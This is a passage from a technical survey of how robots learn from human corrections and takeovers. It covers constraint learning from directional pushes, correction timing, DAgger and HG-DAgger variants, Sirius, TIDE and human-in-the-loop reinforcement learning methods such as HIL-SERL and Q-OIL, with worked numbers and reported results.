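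As long as M is invertible, it can't turn a non-zero velocity into zero, so the correction creates no new places for the arm to get stuck. The arm also can't keep moving away indefinitely, because outside the corrected region the original motion still brings it back. The motion close to the goal hasn't changed, so an arm that gets close will settle there.

These properties don't guarantee that the arm always reaches the goal. Suppose the original motion heads straight for the goal from every side, and corrections turn the velocity by 90 degrees everywhere on a ring around the goal. An arm that reaches the ring will circle forever. A few corrections on one side of the mug are unlikely to produce this, but the proof doesn't exclude it.

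A stable motion can still cause a collision, because stability concerns where the motion ends, not the path it takes. The arm can hit someone's forearm on its way to the mug, since the equation has no term for the person's position. A correction that steers the arm around one hand can also steer it into another. The robot therefore still needs a safety filter, a separate mechanism that checks each action against limits that someone has to specify.

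### Learning a limit from the direction of a push

Limits can be hard to write down; few people could say exactly how far a moving arm may tilt a pitcher before it spills. A constraint rules out any path that breaks the limit, however well that path scores otherwise, whereas a large enough gain on another feature can outweigh an adjustable weight.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, present a way to learn a constraint from corrections. Their robot uses model predictive control (MPC): it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and plans again. It may use only paths that satisfy

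g(ξ) = φ₀(ξ) + θ₁φ₁(ξ) + … + θᵣφᵣ(ξ) ≤ 0

where the φs are features and the r weights are unknown. The robot starts with a box of possible weights, set by a lower and an upper limit for each, and every correction removes part of the box.

Two assumptions determine which weights are ruled out. The first is that corrections, on average, point in a direction that improves the plan. Improving the plan means lowering the cost of the task plus a penalty that rises steeply near the limit of what the person considers safe. Half of all possible directions meet this condition, so the person doesn't need to be precise, and how hard they push makes no difference. The second assumption is that the plan was still safe by the person's standard when the correction came. Each assumption rules out all the weights on one side of a flat boundary.

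One of these boundaries always passes through the weights the robot is currently using. If those weights lay near the edge of the remaining space, a cut might remove only a sliver. The robot therefore uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the space, which guarantees that each correction removes at least 1/r of the volume. This gives a limit on the number of corrections:

K = ln(V_ball / V_box) / ln(1 − 1/r), rounded up

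V_box is the volume of the starting box, and V_ball is the volume of a small ball of weights that would all satisfy the person. If the assumptions hold, no correction removes any of this ball, so the remaining space can't become smaller than the ball. The robot must therefore find acceptable weights before the cuts would shrink the space below V_ball.

For a simulated pendulum with two weights, a box 8 units wide and a ball of radius 0.02, the formula gives a limit of 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues report about 17, apparently because they left π out of the area of the ball. Over 50 runs, the pendulum needed 11.8 corrections on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed 240. For a simulated two-jointed arm with five weights, the formula gives a limit of 69, and the arm needed 25 to 30. The limit rises quickly with the number of weights. With ten weights and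 the pendulum's box width and radius, it would be 560, which is too many to expect from a person. The designer also has to guess the size of the ball, since nobody knows in advance how much variation a person will accept.

A second theorem covers a box that doesn't contain the right weights. In that case, as the number of corrections grows without limit, the remaining space shrinks to nothing against the wall of the box. A real robot gets only a limited number of corrections, so when they run out, the program checks whether its weights are very close to a wall and, if so, reports that the box is probably wrong. This warning is useful but not conclusive, because the right weights might lie just inside the wall. The theorem also assumes that suitable weights exist somewhere outside the box. If the robot lacks a necessary feature, there may be no suitable weights anywhere, and conflicting corrections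 could shrink the space to a point in the middle of the box without triggering the warning.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 people. In two simulation games, they used a keyboard to teach a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot. They succeeded in 89.3% of trials in each game, with about 16 corrections per success. The same people then taught a real arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it. They succeeded in 84% of trials, with 6.9 corrections on average. A pouring trial succeeded if more than 50 grams of water reached the sink, so the success rate didn't directly measure spills.

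The constraint was accurate only where people had corrected the robot. All the drone's targets were above the gate, so players mostly corrected it near the top edge, and the learned constraint matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect that a drone sent to a target below the gate would crash. Likewise, a constraint learned from a week of pouring into tall mugs could be wrong for a low bowl.

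Most failures came from corrections in the wrong direction. Such a correction can make the program cut the right answer out of the space permanently, because the program never restores any part it removes. With adjustable weights, the supervisor can undo a bad push by pushing the other way. The team suggests loosening the cuts slightly or screening out suspicious corrections, but has not tested either.

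### Corrections that come too late

The weakest part of this method is its assumption that the robot is still safe when someone corrects it. Suppose the supervisor pushes the pitcher away only after it has started to tip over someone's hand. The program treats the plan as safe up to that moment, so it discards every constraint that would have forbidden that plan. The correction comes too late to help, and it also teaches the robot that the dangerous plan was acceptable.

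An emergency stop is meant to cover these cases. When the person presses it, the robot halts, and someone restarts it from a safe position. But the algorithm learns nothing from the stop, so the robot can make the same plan again. Like a push, the stop also depends on how quickly the person reacts. In the pouring experiment, the researchers sealed the pot's nozzle during teaching so that a late correction could not spill anything.

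People often correct a robot late. In *Ergodic Imitation with Corrections*, Pang, Anderson-Watson and Fitzsimons asked eight people to correct an arm that made deliberate mistakes while inserting a peg, pouring foam balls and drawing on a whiteboard. Participants typically stepped in two to four seconds after an error began, even though the researchers had told them what kinds of error to expect. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 50 to 100 centimetres in that time. Participants tended to react sooner to errors that threatened a collision than to errors that only spoiled the task. The researchers also measured the delay from the moment the arm left its correct path, which may be well before it becomes dangerous. Some of these corrections would therefore still have met the assumption, but a robot that works close to people can't rely on every correction doing so.

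Because people correct a robot after a delay, the motion just before a correction often contains the mistake. Pang and colleagues' program stores that motion as an example of what to avoid and the corrected path as an example to follow. In a cup-delivery task with four corrections, this reduced the error in the cup's angle by about 20% compared with using the corrected path alone.

But people in the first experiment also corrected motions that had no errors, and spent about as long correcting these as they did correcting mistakes. The researchers suspect that participants had come to expect errors and stepped in early. A program that labels whatever came before a correction as bad would then teach the robot to avoid a motion that was fine.

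### What the moment of a correction shows

The timing of a correction can also help a robot work out what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. The arm sometimes headed for the wrong hole or slightly missed the right one.

The team trained a model to predict when a person would step in, given the arm's path and the hole the person had in mind. They then used Bayes' rule to work backward from the time the person actually stepped in to a probability for each hole. A hole becomes more likely if someone who wanted it would have stepped in at about that time. The team combined this timing evidence with where the person took hold of the gripper and which way they first moved it.

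Adding timing to position and direction improved the early estimate of the target when the analysis covered only corrections that began within the first 70%, 80% or 90% of the motion. It made the estimate worse when corrections from the very end were also included. Timing also did not help once the person had let go, because people usually released the gripper almost exactly over the right hole. It is therefore useful in the short interval when a person is still moving the arm and a robot could start to help before the correction ends.

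The data also cast doubt on the common assumption that people intervene because of how far a path falls short of the best one. A model that used seven properties of the motion, including its smoothness and whether it headed straight for the target, predicted interventions better than one that used only the path's efficiency. Losey and colleagues and Bobu and colleagues both rely on this assumption to interpret pushes.

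Many people waited until the arm had almost finished before correcting it. They had little reason to hurry, since a misplaced block hurts nobody. People might step in sooner if the arm were moving a pitcher of hot water. Wang and colleagues used only recorded data and have not yet built the timing estimate into a robot that responds while someone is holding its arm.

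## How does a takeover become training data for a neural network policy?

A push on the pouring robot's arm changes a few weights whose meaning the designer chose, but a neural network policy can have billions of weights, and none of them stands for "carry the pitcher low". Changing the policy's behaviour requires training it on examples that pair what the robot sensed with an action. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, adjusts the network until it gives each recorded action a high probability in the situation where it was recorded.

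During a takeover, the supervisor steers the robot while its sensors are running, which produces training examples that pair sensor readings with the supervisor's actions. The recording also contains the robot's own actions before and after the takeover, and training methods differ mainly in what they do with those actions.

### DAgger

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works in rounds:

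1. An expert performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording.
2. The robot runs that policy, and the program records every situation it reaches.
3. The expert gives the right action for each of those situations.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, the program keeps the policy that does best in a validation test.

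One test of DAgger used Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. When the program only copied the expert's driving, training on more laps made no difference because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, which gathered one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

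The expert can also take some of the actions in step 2. At each moment the program uses the expert's action with probability β and the policy's action otherwise, and β shrinks from round to round. In the game Super Mario Bros., halving β each round worked slightly better than giving the policy full control from the second round. Ross and colleagues suggest this was because early policies often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, and the program kept recording the same situation until one of the expert's actions freed him.

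The expert in that game was a planning program, which can name the right action at any instant. People find this much harder.

### Letting the supervisor take over

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *HG-DAgger* that people steer partly by feeling how a vehicle responds. If β is zero, the car doesn't respond when the driver turns the wheel. If β is between zero and one, control keeps switching between the driver and the program, and the steering seems to lag. Drivers then tend to overcorrect, and the program records their overcorrections as examples of correct steering.

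In human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take control and keeps it until handing it back:

action = g × (supervisor's action) + (1 − g) × (policy's action)

Here g is 1 while the supervisor is in control and 0 otherwise. The program adds only the pairs recorded while g is 1 to the training data. After each round, the program retrains the policy on the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far.

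Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and behavioural cloning on a two-lane road full of stationary cars. Every method started from the same 10,000 examples and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, perhaps because the human driver had less and less control. They then tested the policies in a real car with simulated obstacles. The behavioural cloning policy had one collision and left the road six times, the DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Judging by the reported rates, the first two policies drove only about a kilometre each, so a difference of one collision means little, and Kelly and colleagues caution that the data were limited.

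The researchers also used takeovers to set a threshold for risky situations. Their policy was a group of networks, and they measured how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these measurements. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often when it started in situations where disagreement was above the threshold as when it started in situations where disagreement was below it.

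HG-DAgger depends on a supervisor who can spot danger and react quickly. It also assumes that the robot can sense whatever prompted the takeover. If the supervisor lifts the pitcher because they hear a child running up behind the robot, the recording shows a sudden lift with no visible cause, and the network may learn to lift the pitcher at odd moments.

The method is old but still in use. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* uses it as a baseline for improving a vision-language-action policy.

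### The moments before a takeover

HG-DAgger discards everything the robot did by itself, which is usually most of the recording. Some of that data is worth keeping, since the robot often works well for long stretches, but the rest includes the mistakes that led to takeovers.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, describe a system called Sirius that sorts the data by timing. It puts every recorded action into one of four classes: demonstrations, takeovers, the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover, and the robot's other actions. The program then gives each class c a weight:

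w(c) = P*(c) / P(c)

P(c) is the class's share of the data, and P*(c) is the share it should have in training. Liu and colleagues set P* to one half for takeovers and to zero for the actions just before them. Demonstrations keep their true share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. With invented shares, the weights work out like this:

| Class | Share of the data | Share in training | Weight |
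|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

An action from a takeover therefore counts about 11 times as much as one the robot took without trouble. In simulation, a one-half share for takeovers worked best. A smaller share underused them, and a larger one made the training data less varied.

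Liu and colleagues compared Sirius with an earlier method that also raises takeovers to half of the training data but treats everything else as a single class. After three rounds, Sirius's success rate was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on a real arm that inserted gears and packed coffee pods. The real-arm comparison used 32 attempts per method and one training run.

They also tested which episodes to delete when storage runs out. The best rule was to delete those with the fewest takeovers first. With only 500 episodes kept, out of more than 3,000 on one simulated task and 1,600 on the other, the policy did at least as well as with all the data and trained twice as fast. The robot had needed the least help in the deleted episodes, so it presumably had little left to learn from them.

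The window of 15 actions, about two seconds, was based on one operator's reaction time. Pang and colleagues found that people often take longer, so a slow supervisor's data would still contain the start of many mistakes, labelled as ordinary robot actions. If a supervisor steps in early, the window removes good actions instead.

The first moments of a takeover seem especially useful. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025), a study of tasks in which the robot presses against objects, sampled the recording four times as densely just after each takeover began. This made the learned corrections quicker and more accurate.

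### What it means when nobody steps in

Sirius ignores the actions before a takeover, but they can serve as examples of what to avoid. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a policy trained only on takeovers learns to recover from trouble but is not directly trained to avoid it. For example, the pouring robot might keep carrying the pitcher to the edge of the table, even after becoming very good at pulling it back.

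Their program learns a cost Q for every action in every situation, and the policy chooses the action with the lowest cost. Each recording places three kinds of constraint on Q:

- Q must be at most B, a fixed threshold, for actions the supervisor allowed.
- Q must be above B for the robot's actions just before a takeover.
- During a takeover, the supervisor's action must cost less than every alternative.

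Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. Suppose B is 0, and the program gives a cost of 0.4 to carrying the pitcher at chest height. If the supervisor watches this and does nothing, the penalty is 0.4, and training lowers the cost. If the supervisor takes over when the pitcher is near the table's edge, at a cost of −0.2, the penalty is 0.2, and training raises the cost. Training treats the supervisor's inaction as a sign that the action was good enough, though not necessarily the best.

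Spencer and colleagues taught a one-tenth-scale car to turn a sharp corner by choosing among 64 short manoeuvres. The car learned to avoid collisions from 311 moments of human control. HG-DAgger needed only 223, and half as much driving overall, but its car weaved from side to side. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Spencer's method and 0.0114 for a human driver. Approving smooth stretches apparently improved the car's driving style more than it sped up learning to drive safely.

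In simulation, the car learned more slowly when the expert stepped in too rarely or too often. Stepping in too often left the car few of its own mistakes to learn from. With either method, an expert with inconsistent standards limited how good the policy could get.

Inaction is ambiguous, however. A supervisor may let a poor action pass because the controls are awkward or because little is at stake. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into a formula for the chance of a takeover:

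P(takeover) = Φ(value of the supervisor's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%, and c is the effort of taking over. The formula uses the action the supervisor expects from the robot, since people usually have to decide whether to take over before they see what the robot does.

Suppose the supervisor's own action is worth 2.0, c is 1, and the pitcher is full of hot water. If the supervisor expects the robot to make a clumsy movement worth 0.5, the chance of a takeover is Φ(0.5), or 69%. With an empty pitcher, the same movement might be worth 1.7, and the chance falls to Φ(−0.7), or 24%. The supervisor's inaction is therefore weaker evidence that the robot's action was good when a mistake would do little harm.

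The program doesn't have these values, so it uses the probabilities that the policy network gives to different actions. A second network estimates what the supervisor expects of the robot. Training adjusts both networks to predict when the supervisor took over, and adjusts the policy to match what the supervisor then did. It uses every moment of the recording, including those without a takeover. The robot runs only the policy network when it is in use.

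On a real arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole, the method reached 80% success after four rounds of three episodes each. HG-DAgger, Sirius and similar methods improved little on the same schedule. Most of the other comparisons used simulated supervisors that took over according to the method's own formula, which gives it an advantage it might not have with real people. But in a study with ten participants, the formula predicted real takeovers better than a network trained only to classify them. Korkmaz and Bıyık note that the formula uses only the current moment, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do.

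### A correction as a set of acceptable actions

During a takeover, the supervisor might lower the pitcher at 4 centimetres a second. Another speed would probably have worked just as well, and the supervisor's hand may have shaken. Behavioural cloning still trains the policy to match the recorded speed exactly, and a flexible network can learn to reproduce the shaking along with the intended movement.

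Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, replace the exact answer with a set of acceptable actions. Their method, CLIC, requires the set to include the human's action and exclude the robot's. If the human controlled the robot directly, the set is a ball around the human's action:

radius = (1 − ε) × (distance between the human's action and the robot's)

The designer chooses ε between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot was lowering the pitcher at 10 centimetres a second when the supervisor slowed it to 4, and ε is 0.5. The radius is 3, so the set of acceptable speeds runs from 1 to 7. If the robot later tries 6.5 in the same situation and the supervisor changes it to 5, the second set runs from 4.25 to 5.75. Only speeds in both sets remain acceptable, and here that is the whole second set because it lies inside the first. As ε approaches 1, each set shrinks to a point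 and the method becomes behavioural cloning again.

If the supervisor indicates only a direction, such as "slower", CLIC accepts a cone of actions that lie in that direction from the robot's action. A ball of actions would be misleading because the supervisor didn't say how much slower.

A robot almost never meets exactly the same situation twice, so the program doesn't store the sets and intersect them. Instead, it trains the network to move probability into the set for each correction and relies on it to generalize to similar situations. The sets have soft edges, which leaves some room for mistaken corrections.

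Li and colleagues compared CLIC with Diffusion Policy, a widely used kind of network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. These are the average success rates on four simulated tasks:

| Method | Accurate corrections | Corrections with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| CLIC with balls | 97.4% | 93.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 96.0% | 34.0% |
| HG-DAgger | 77.6% | 17.2% |

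Treating corrections as sets did not hurt performance when the corrections were accurate, and it helped a great deal when they weren't. A version of Diffusion Policy designed for corrupted data reached 79.5% with the same random errors, so a large part of the gap comes from using a method designed for clean data. All the methods learned from a program that checked the robot unusually often, at every second step.

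The shape of the set has to suit the correction. When the teacher gave only directions, CLIC succeeded in 93.3% of attempts with cone-shaped sets and in none with ball-shaped sets. Li and colleagues leave the choice of shape to the designer, who has to know in advance what kind of corrections people will give.

### How much of the network to change

After choosing the data, the designer decides which part of the policy can change. HG-DAgger retrains the policy to produce the corrected actions directly. Another option is a residual policy, which learns a small adjustment to add to the actions of an unchanged policy. A residual policy takes little compute to train, but the method does not ensure that the combined action is sensible.

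*FlowDAgger* (2026) compared methods on 12 simulated tasks and found that a residual policy learned erratically and on some tasks ended up worse than the policy it was meant to improve. The paper proposes a different adjustment for policies that generate actions from random numbers. Different numbers produce different movements, so a small added network learns to choose them, and the robot's movements stay among those the original policy could already produce. This raised the success rate by 0.25 on average and did best on eight of the 12 tasks, using about 8 gigabytes of memory. The residual policy did slightly better at locking a door, where a small, constant shift was enough. A policy steered this way presumably can't learn a movement entirely outside its repertoire, such as removing a lid if it has never seen one removed.

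### Training while the robot works

Gu and colleagues' system, TIDE, retrains almost the entire network during the working session. Its policy has 3 billion parameters and predicts the next video frames along with a 50-step action chunk. Before the session, the team trains the policy on ordinary demonstrations of the task.

During the session, the system records whether the operator or the network produced each action. It labels a 50-action chunk "human" if the operator produced every action and "policy" if the network did. It leaves mixed chunks out of training. The label describes only the source of the actions, not their quality.

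The network receives this label as an extra input during training, so it can learn to associate different behaviour with each source. When the robot works by itself, the system always sets the label to "human". This lets TIDE train on the robot's own actions without teaching the robot to prefer them. Unlike Sirius, TIDE keeps the moments before a takeover. If the robot tips the pitcher too early and the operator rescues the episode, the chunk containing the mistake enters the data labelled as the policy's. TIDE accepts only successful episodes, which introduces its own bias.

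Training runs in the background, taking one step for every five new frames in accepted episodes. A new checkpoint comes out after every five accepted episodes and takes effect only between episodes.

One of the four test tasks was to insert a screwdriver bit into a holder. The session produced 41 accepted episodes with 38,839 frames, or 21.6 minutes of motion. The operator controlled 1,432 of those frames (3.69%), or about 48 seconds. At 0.2 training steps per frame and roughly 0.4 seconds per step, training would have taken about 52 minutes, so computing speed limited the session more than the robot's movements did.

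Those 48 seconds of human control supplied about 42% of all training examples, because the trainer draws five examples from the session for every one from the original demonstrations and splits the session's examples equally between human and policy chunks. If the operator was clumsy for a few seconds, the network would have been trained on those clumsy movements many times.

The rule about mixed chunks can also exclude corrections the robot may need to learn from, such as a quick nudge that saves an insertion. At 30 frames a second, a chunk lasts 1.7 seconds, so a shorter takeover produces no human chunks. Human control averaged 1.2 seconds per episode.

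After training, the robot attempted the insertion 20 times without help. The team scored its progress by the share of stages it completed, counting picking up the bit and inserting it as one stage each:

| Training data from the session | Task progress |
|---|---|
| Human and policy chunks, with source labels | 80.0% |
| Human chunks only | 67.5% |
| Human and policy chunks, without source labels | 65.0% |

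The robot's own actions helped only when labels let the network tell them apart from the operator's. With these labels, the robot completed six more of the 40 stages. This result is promising, but it comes from one task and one training session per version.

TIDE does all this without estimating how good an action is, unlike reinforcement learning from takeovers. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) reports 99% success at inserting a USB plug after 30 minutes of such reinforcement learning.

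### Is it worth updating during the session?

Gu and colleagues got comparable final performance whether they updated the policy during collection or kept the starting policy fixed and trained it afterwards. Both approaches made more progress on all four tasks than extra demonstrations did, so the gains seem to have come mainly from the takeovers and how the system used them, not from updating the policy during the session.

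This is somewhat surprising, because DAgger is based on the idea that each new policy reaches new situations and needs data from them. Perhaps the policy changed too little in under an hour to reach many new ones. In simulation, however, Ai and colleagues found that four rounds worked modestly better than a single batch.

Frequent updates can also do harm. *Compliant Residual DAgger* compared updating the policy once, after 50 corrections, with updating it after the first 20 and then after every ten more. With frequent updates, training became unstable and the person had to make larger and larger corrections. The policy was a residual one, which may be more fragile than the full network in TIDE.

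The remaining advantage of updating during the session is that the robot can become useful sooner. In bit insertion, the operator's share of control fell as the session went on, though Gu and colleagues caution that other changes over time could also explain this. Becoming useful sooner matters if the robot is doing real work while it learns and its mistakes do little harm. For a robot that pours hot water, it is better to keep the policy fixed, collect the takeovers and train afterwards, since this appears to reduce performance only slightly and leaves time to test the new checkpoint. But the comparison covers only sessions of less than an hour. Over months of work, with new kitchens and new pitchers, a fixed policy could fall much further behind, and Gu and colleagues have not tested repeated sessions or whether the network retains what it learned.

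## Can a robot learn more from a takeover than to copy it?

Most of the training methods so far treat the supervisor's action as right or nearly right. Researchers have since measured how often that action is better than what the robot was about to do.

### How good are people's corrections?

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. All eight already knew how to steer a robot remotely, and they could take over whenever they liked.

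The team needed a standard for judging each correction. For each task they trained a separate reference policy by trial and error, together with a value estimate, which predicts how soon the reference policy would finish the task after a given action. If it would need n more steps, the action's value is roughly

Q = γⁿ

where γ is slightly less than 1. With γ at 0.99, an action that leaves 50 steps to go is worth 0.61, and one that leaves 70 steps is worth 0.49. The team then compared the value of the person's action with the value of the robot's action in the same situation.

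The person's action had the higher value in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Choosing at random between the two actions would pick the higher-value one 50% of the time. On average, a takeover action left 3.16 times as many steps to go as the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for actions in full demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm ended up further from finishing than when the person took control.

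These figures depend on the reference policy, which has its own way of doing each task. If it grips an object from the right, a person who starts a good grip from the left may get a lower score. The value estimate is also probably least reliable in the unusual positions where people take over. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the problem also occurs outside simulation, as the experiments with humanoid robots below show.

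People mostly stepped in when the arm had stopped making progress, not after a single bad action. In recordings kept aside for testing, a rule based on progress over the previous nine steps caught 61% of the takeovers, while a rule based on the quality of the current action caught 45%. Most of the moments the progress rule flagged were false alarms.

### Learning from outcomes

Reinforcement learning judges actions by what happens afterwards. The robot tries things, a reward marks the attempts that succeed, and a program learns which actions tend to lead to success. In most of the systems below, the reward is 1 when the task is complete and 0 at every other step. After each step, the program moves its value estimate for the action towards

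r + γ Q(next situation, next action)

where r is the reward for that step. When the mug is full, the last action gets a value of 1, the action before it gets 0.99, and an action 100 steps earlier gets 0.37. The program trains the policy to prefer actions with higher values. Since delay lowers the value, this also favours quicker ways of doing the task.

A takeover is then one more piece of experience. The value of the supervisor's action rises if it led to a full mug; otherwise it stays low, and training doesn't push the policy towards that action. The policy can even surpass the supervisor by settling on an action that nobody demonstrated.

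But the robot needs some successes to learn from. An arm moving at random beside a pitcher will almost never fill a mug, so every value stays at zero. Demonstrations and takeovers bring the robot to situations where it is close to success.

RLIF, a 2024 method that Teegavarapu and colleagues used for comparison, learns from the supervisor's decision to step in by giving a negative reward to the robot's situation just before each takeover. The supervisor has to recognise trouble but doesn't need to know how to fix it. However, the penalty doesn't show the robot what to do instead, and the robot may learn to avoid takeovers without avoiding mistakes. If people usually step in after a stall, the last action before the takeover may also not be the one that caused the problem.

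### Storing takeovers with the robot's own experience

HIL-SERL uses the supervisor's actions as well. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, which appeared in Science Robotics in 2025, describe how it works:

1. The operator spends about five minutes recording examples of success and failure. A classifier learns from them to recognise a finished task in the camera images and supplies the reward.
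2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which go into a demonstration collection.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches and takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that can move the arm in any direction.
4. The robot's own actions go into a separate practice collection. Takeover actions go into both.
5. Each training batch draws half its examples from each collection.

Takeovers therefore make up a larger share of the program's training examples than of the recording, but the value estimate still determines which actions the policy adopts.

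The team compared HIL-SERL with copying. On most tasks, the copying policy used HG-DAgger with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. These are five of the tasks, with 100 test attempts each:

| Task | Training time | Success, copying | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt, copying | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 hours | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
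| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

Across all tasks, the average success rate was 49.7% for copying and 100% for HIL-SERL. The true failure rate after 100 successes in 100 attempts could still be as high as about 3%, but that is far lower than the failure rate for copying. The operator's share of control fell to zero during training, although someone had to keep watching.

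The robot did much worse without the takeovers. When the team replaced them with extra demonstrations, for a total of 200, success fell to 48% for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. With neither demonstrations nor takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks tested this way.

Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because this inflates the value estimate and can make training unstable. If a person rescues every pour, then in the recordings, success follows situations the robot can't handle alone, so the robot learns to rate those situations too highly.

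HIL-SERL did less well in *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on three different tasks. It succeeded in 98% of attempts at pressing a bell, but in only 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving a sandbag. Copying did worse, at 64%, 26% and 12%. A ball rolls unpredictably and a sandbag changes shape, so similar actions can have different results, which makes the value of each action hard to learn from a reward that arrives only at the end.

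Copying takeovers can also work better than reinforcement learning when training is short. Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise simulated robots. HIL-SERL and RLIF, which use reinforcement learning, failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps, while the robots that copied takeovers made some progress.

### Using a takeover as a hint

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus to the reward for every action a person takes. The policy then tries similar actions more often, even before they have led to success. As the robot improves and takeovers become rare, the bonus has less influence and the task reward determines what the policy learns.

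A bonus like this can teach the policy to get stuck. Suppose the pouring robot gets stuck and the supervisor steers it for 20 steps, each earning a bonus of 0.025. With γ at 0.99, the discounted bonuses add up to about 0.45, and the usual update passes this value back to the moment before the takeover. Being stuck is then valued as highly as being 80 steps from a full mug.

Q-OIL uses two value estimates to prevent this. The first learns only from the task reward. The second, which trains the policy, adds the bonus for the current action but takes the value of all later steps from the first estimate. Each of the supervisor's actions therefore gains 0.025 in value, and the bonus doesn't raise the value of actions before the takeover.

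The team tested Q-OIL on a two-armed robot, using it to learn adjustments to a frozen vision-language-action policy. The robot put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 15 of 30 attempts, compared with none for a method that combined reinforcement learning with copying but had no bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the other method. People controlled the robot for 18.1% of the training steps on the bag task, compared with 25.2% for the other method, and for 10.7% on the bean task, compared with 23.8%.

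Q-OIL's advantage over copying depended on how good the corrections were. In simulations that varied the supervisor's skill, the advantage was largest with the weakest supervisors, while copying was competitive with Q-OIL when the supervisor always succeeded. Copying is therefore a reasonable choice when the supervisor is an expert with good controls.

Mo and colleagues use the value estimate to set how strongly a correction influences the policy:

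weight = σ(Q(supervisor's action) − Q(robot's current action))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and converts 0 to 0.5. Training moves the policy towards the supervisor's action and away from the rejected one, in proportion to this weight. The weight falls as the robot's own choice improves. The method, OHP-RL, reached 100% on the bell, 70% on the ball and 68% on the sandbag.

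OHP-RL also performed better when corrections were vague. In one test, the supervisor pulled the arm away from danger without moving it closer to the goal. OHP-RL's success rate with the sandbag fell from 68% to 52%, while the rate for a method that partly imitates the supervisor fell from 66% to 30%. Such corrections matter because someone who sees hot water heading for a hand will pull the pitcher away without showing the robot how to pour better.

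### When to adjust, and in which directions

In *When, Where, and What to Correct*, Singh, Caniot and colleagues (2026) use human corrections only to learn when the robot needs help and which way people tend to move it, not as examples of what to do. Their method, Adaptive Residual Correction (ARC), is a residual policy added to the robot's original policy, which stays frozen.

The team tested ARC on the right arm of a Miroki humanoid robot, which had to stack trays, insert a marker into a narrow groove and stack cups in a fixed holder. The frozen policies, each trained on about 55 demonstrations, usually moved the arm to the right area but then missed by a little.

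For each task, a person watched 8 to 10 attempts and nudged the arm with a SpaceMouse when necessary. Each nudge added to the policy's action without replacing it. ARC's own adjustments work in the same way:

action = policy's action + g × adjustment

Here g is 1 when the adjustment is switched on and 0 otherwise.

A classifier learns when to switch it on, using the five moments before each correction began as positive examples. It ignores the moments during a correction because, by then, the person has moved the arm somewhere the robot wouldn't have reached alone. The classifier switched on in all ten unassisted attempts, while one that Singh and colleagues trained on the moments during corrections never did. But for the marker, it recognised only 17 of 36 corrections in recordings it hadn't trained on.

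The program then works out the useful directions. The arm has seven joints, so each correction r is a list of seven changes in angle. People rarely change one joint at a time. Moving the marker sideways might turn the shoulder about twice as far as the elbow every time, for example, and a fixed combination like this counts as one direction. To find these combinations, the program computes the matrix

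M = (1/N) Σ r rᵀ

from all N recorded corrections and keeps its leading eigenvectors, which are the directions in which people made the largest corrections overall. Three directions for the trays and two for each of the other tasks accounted for 96.0% to 97.7% of the total squared size of the corrections. The robot therefore has to learn two or three numbers at each moment instead of seven.

To learn those numbers, the robot practises without any human corrections. In each attempt it picks one direction, forwards or backwards, and applies the same adjustment whenever the classifier switches on. Keeping the adjustment constant makes it easier to tell whether it helped. After each of two rounds of practice, reinforcement learning uses the outcomes to fit an adjustment to each situation. The paper gives no training time in hours. These were the results in 12 attempts per task:

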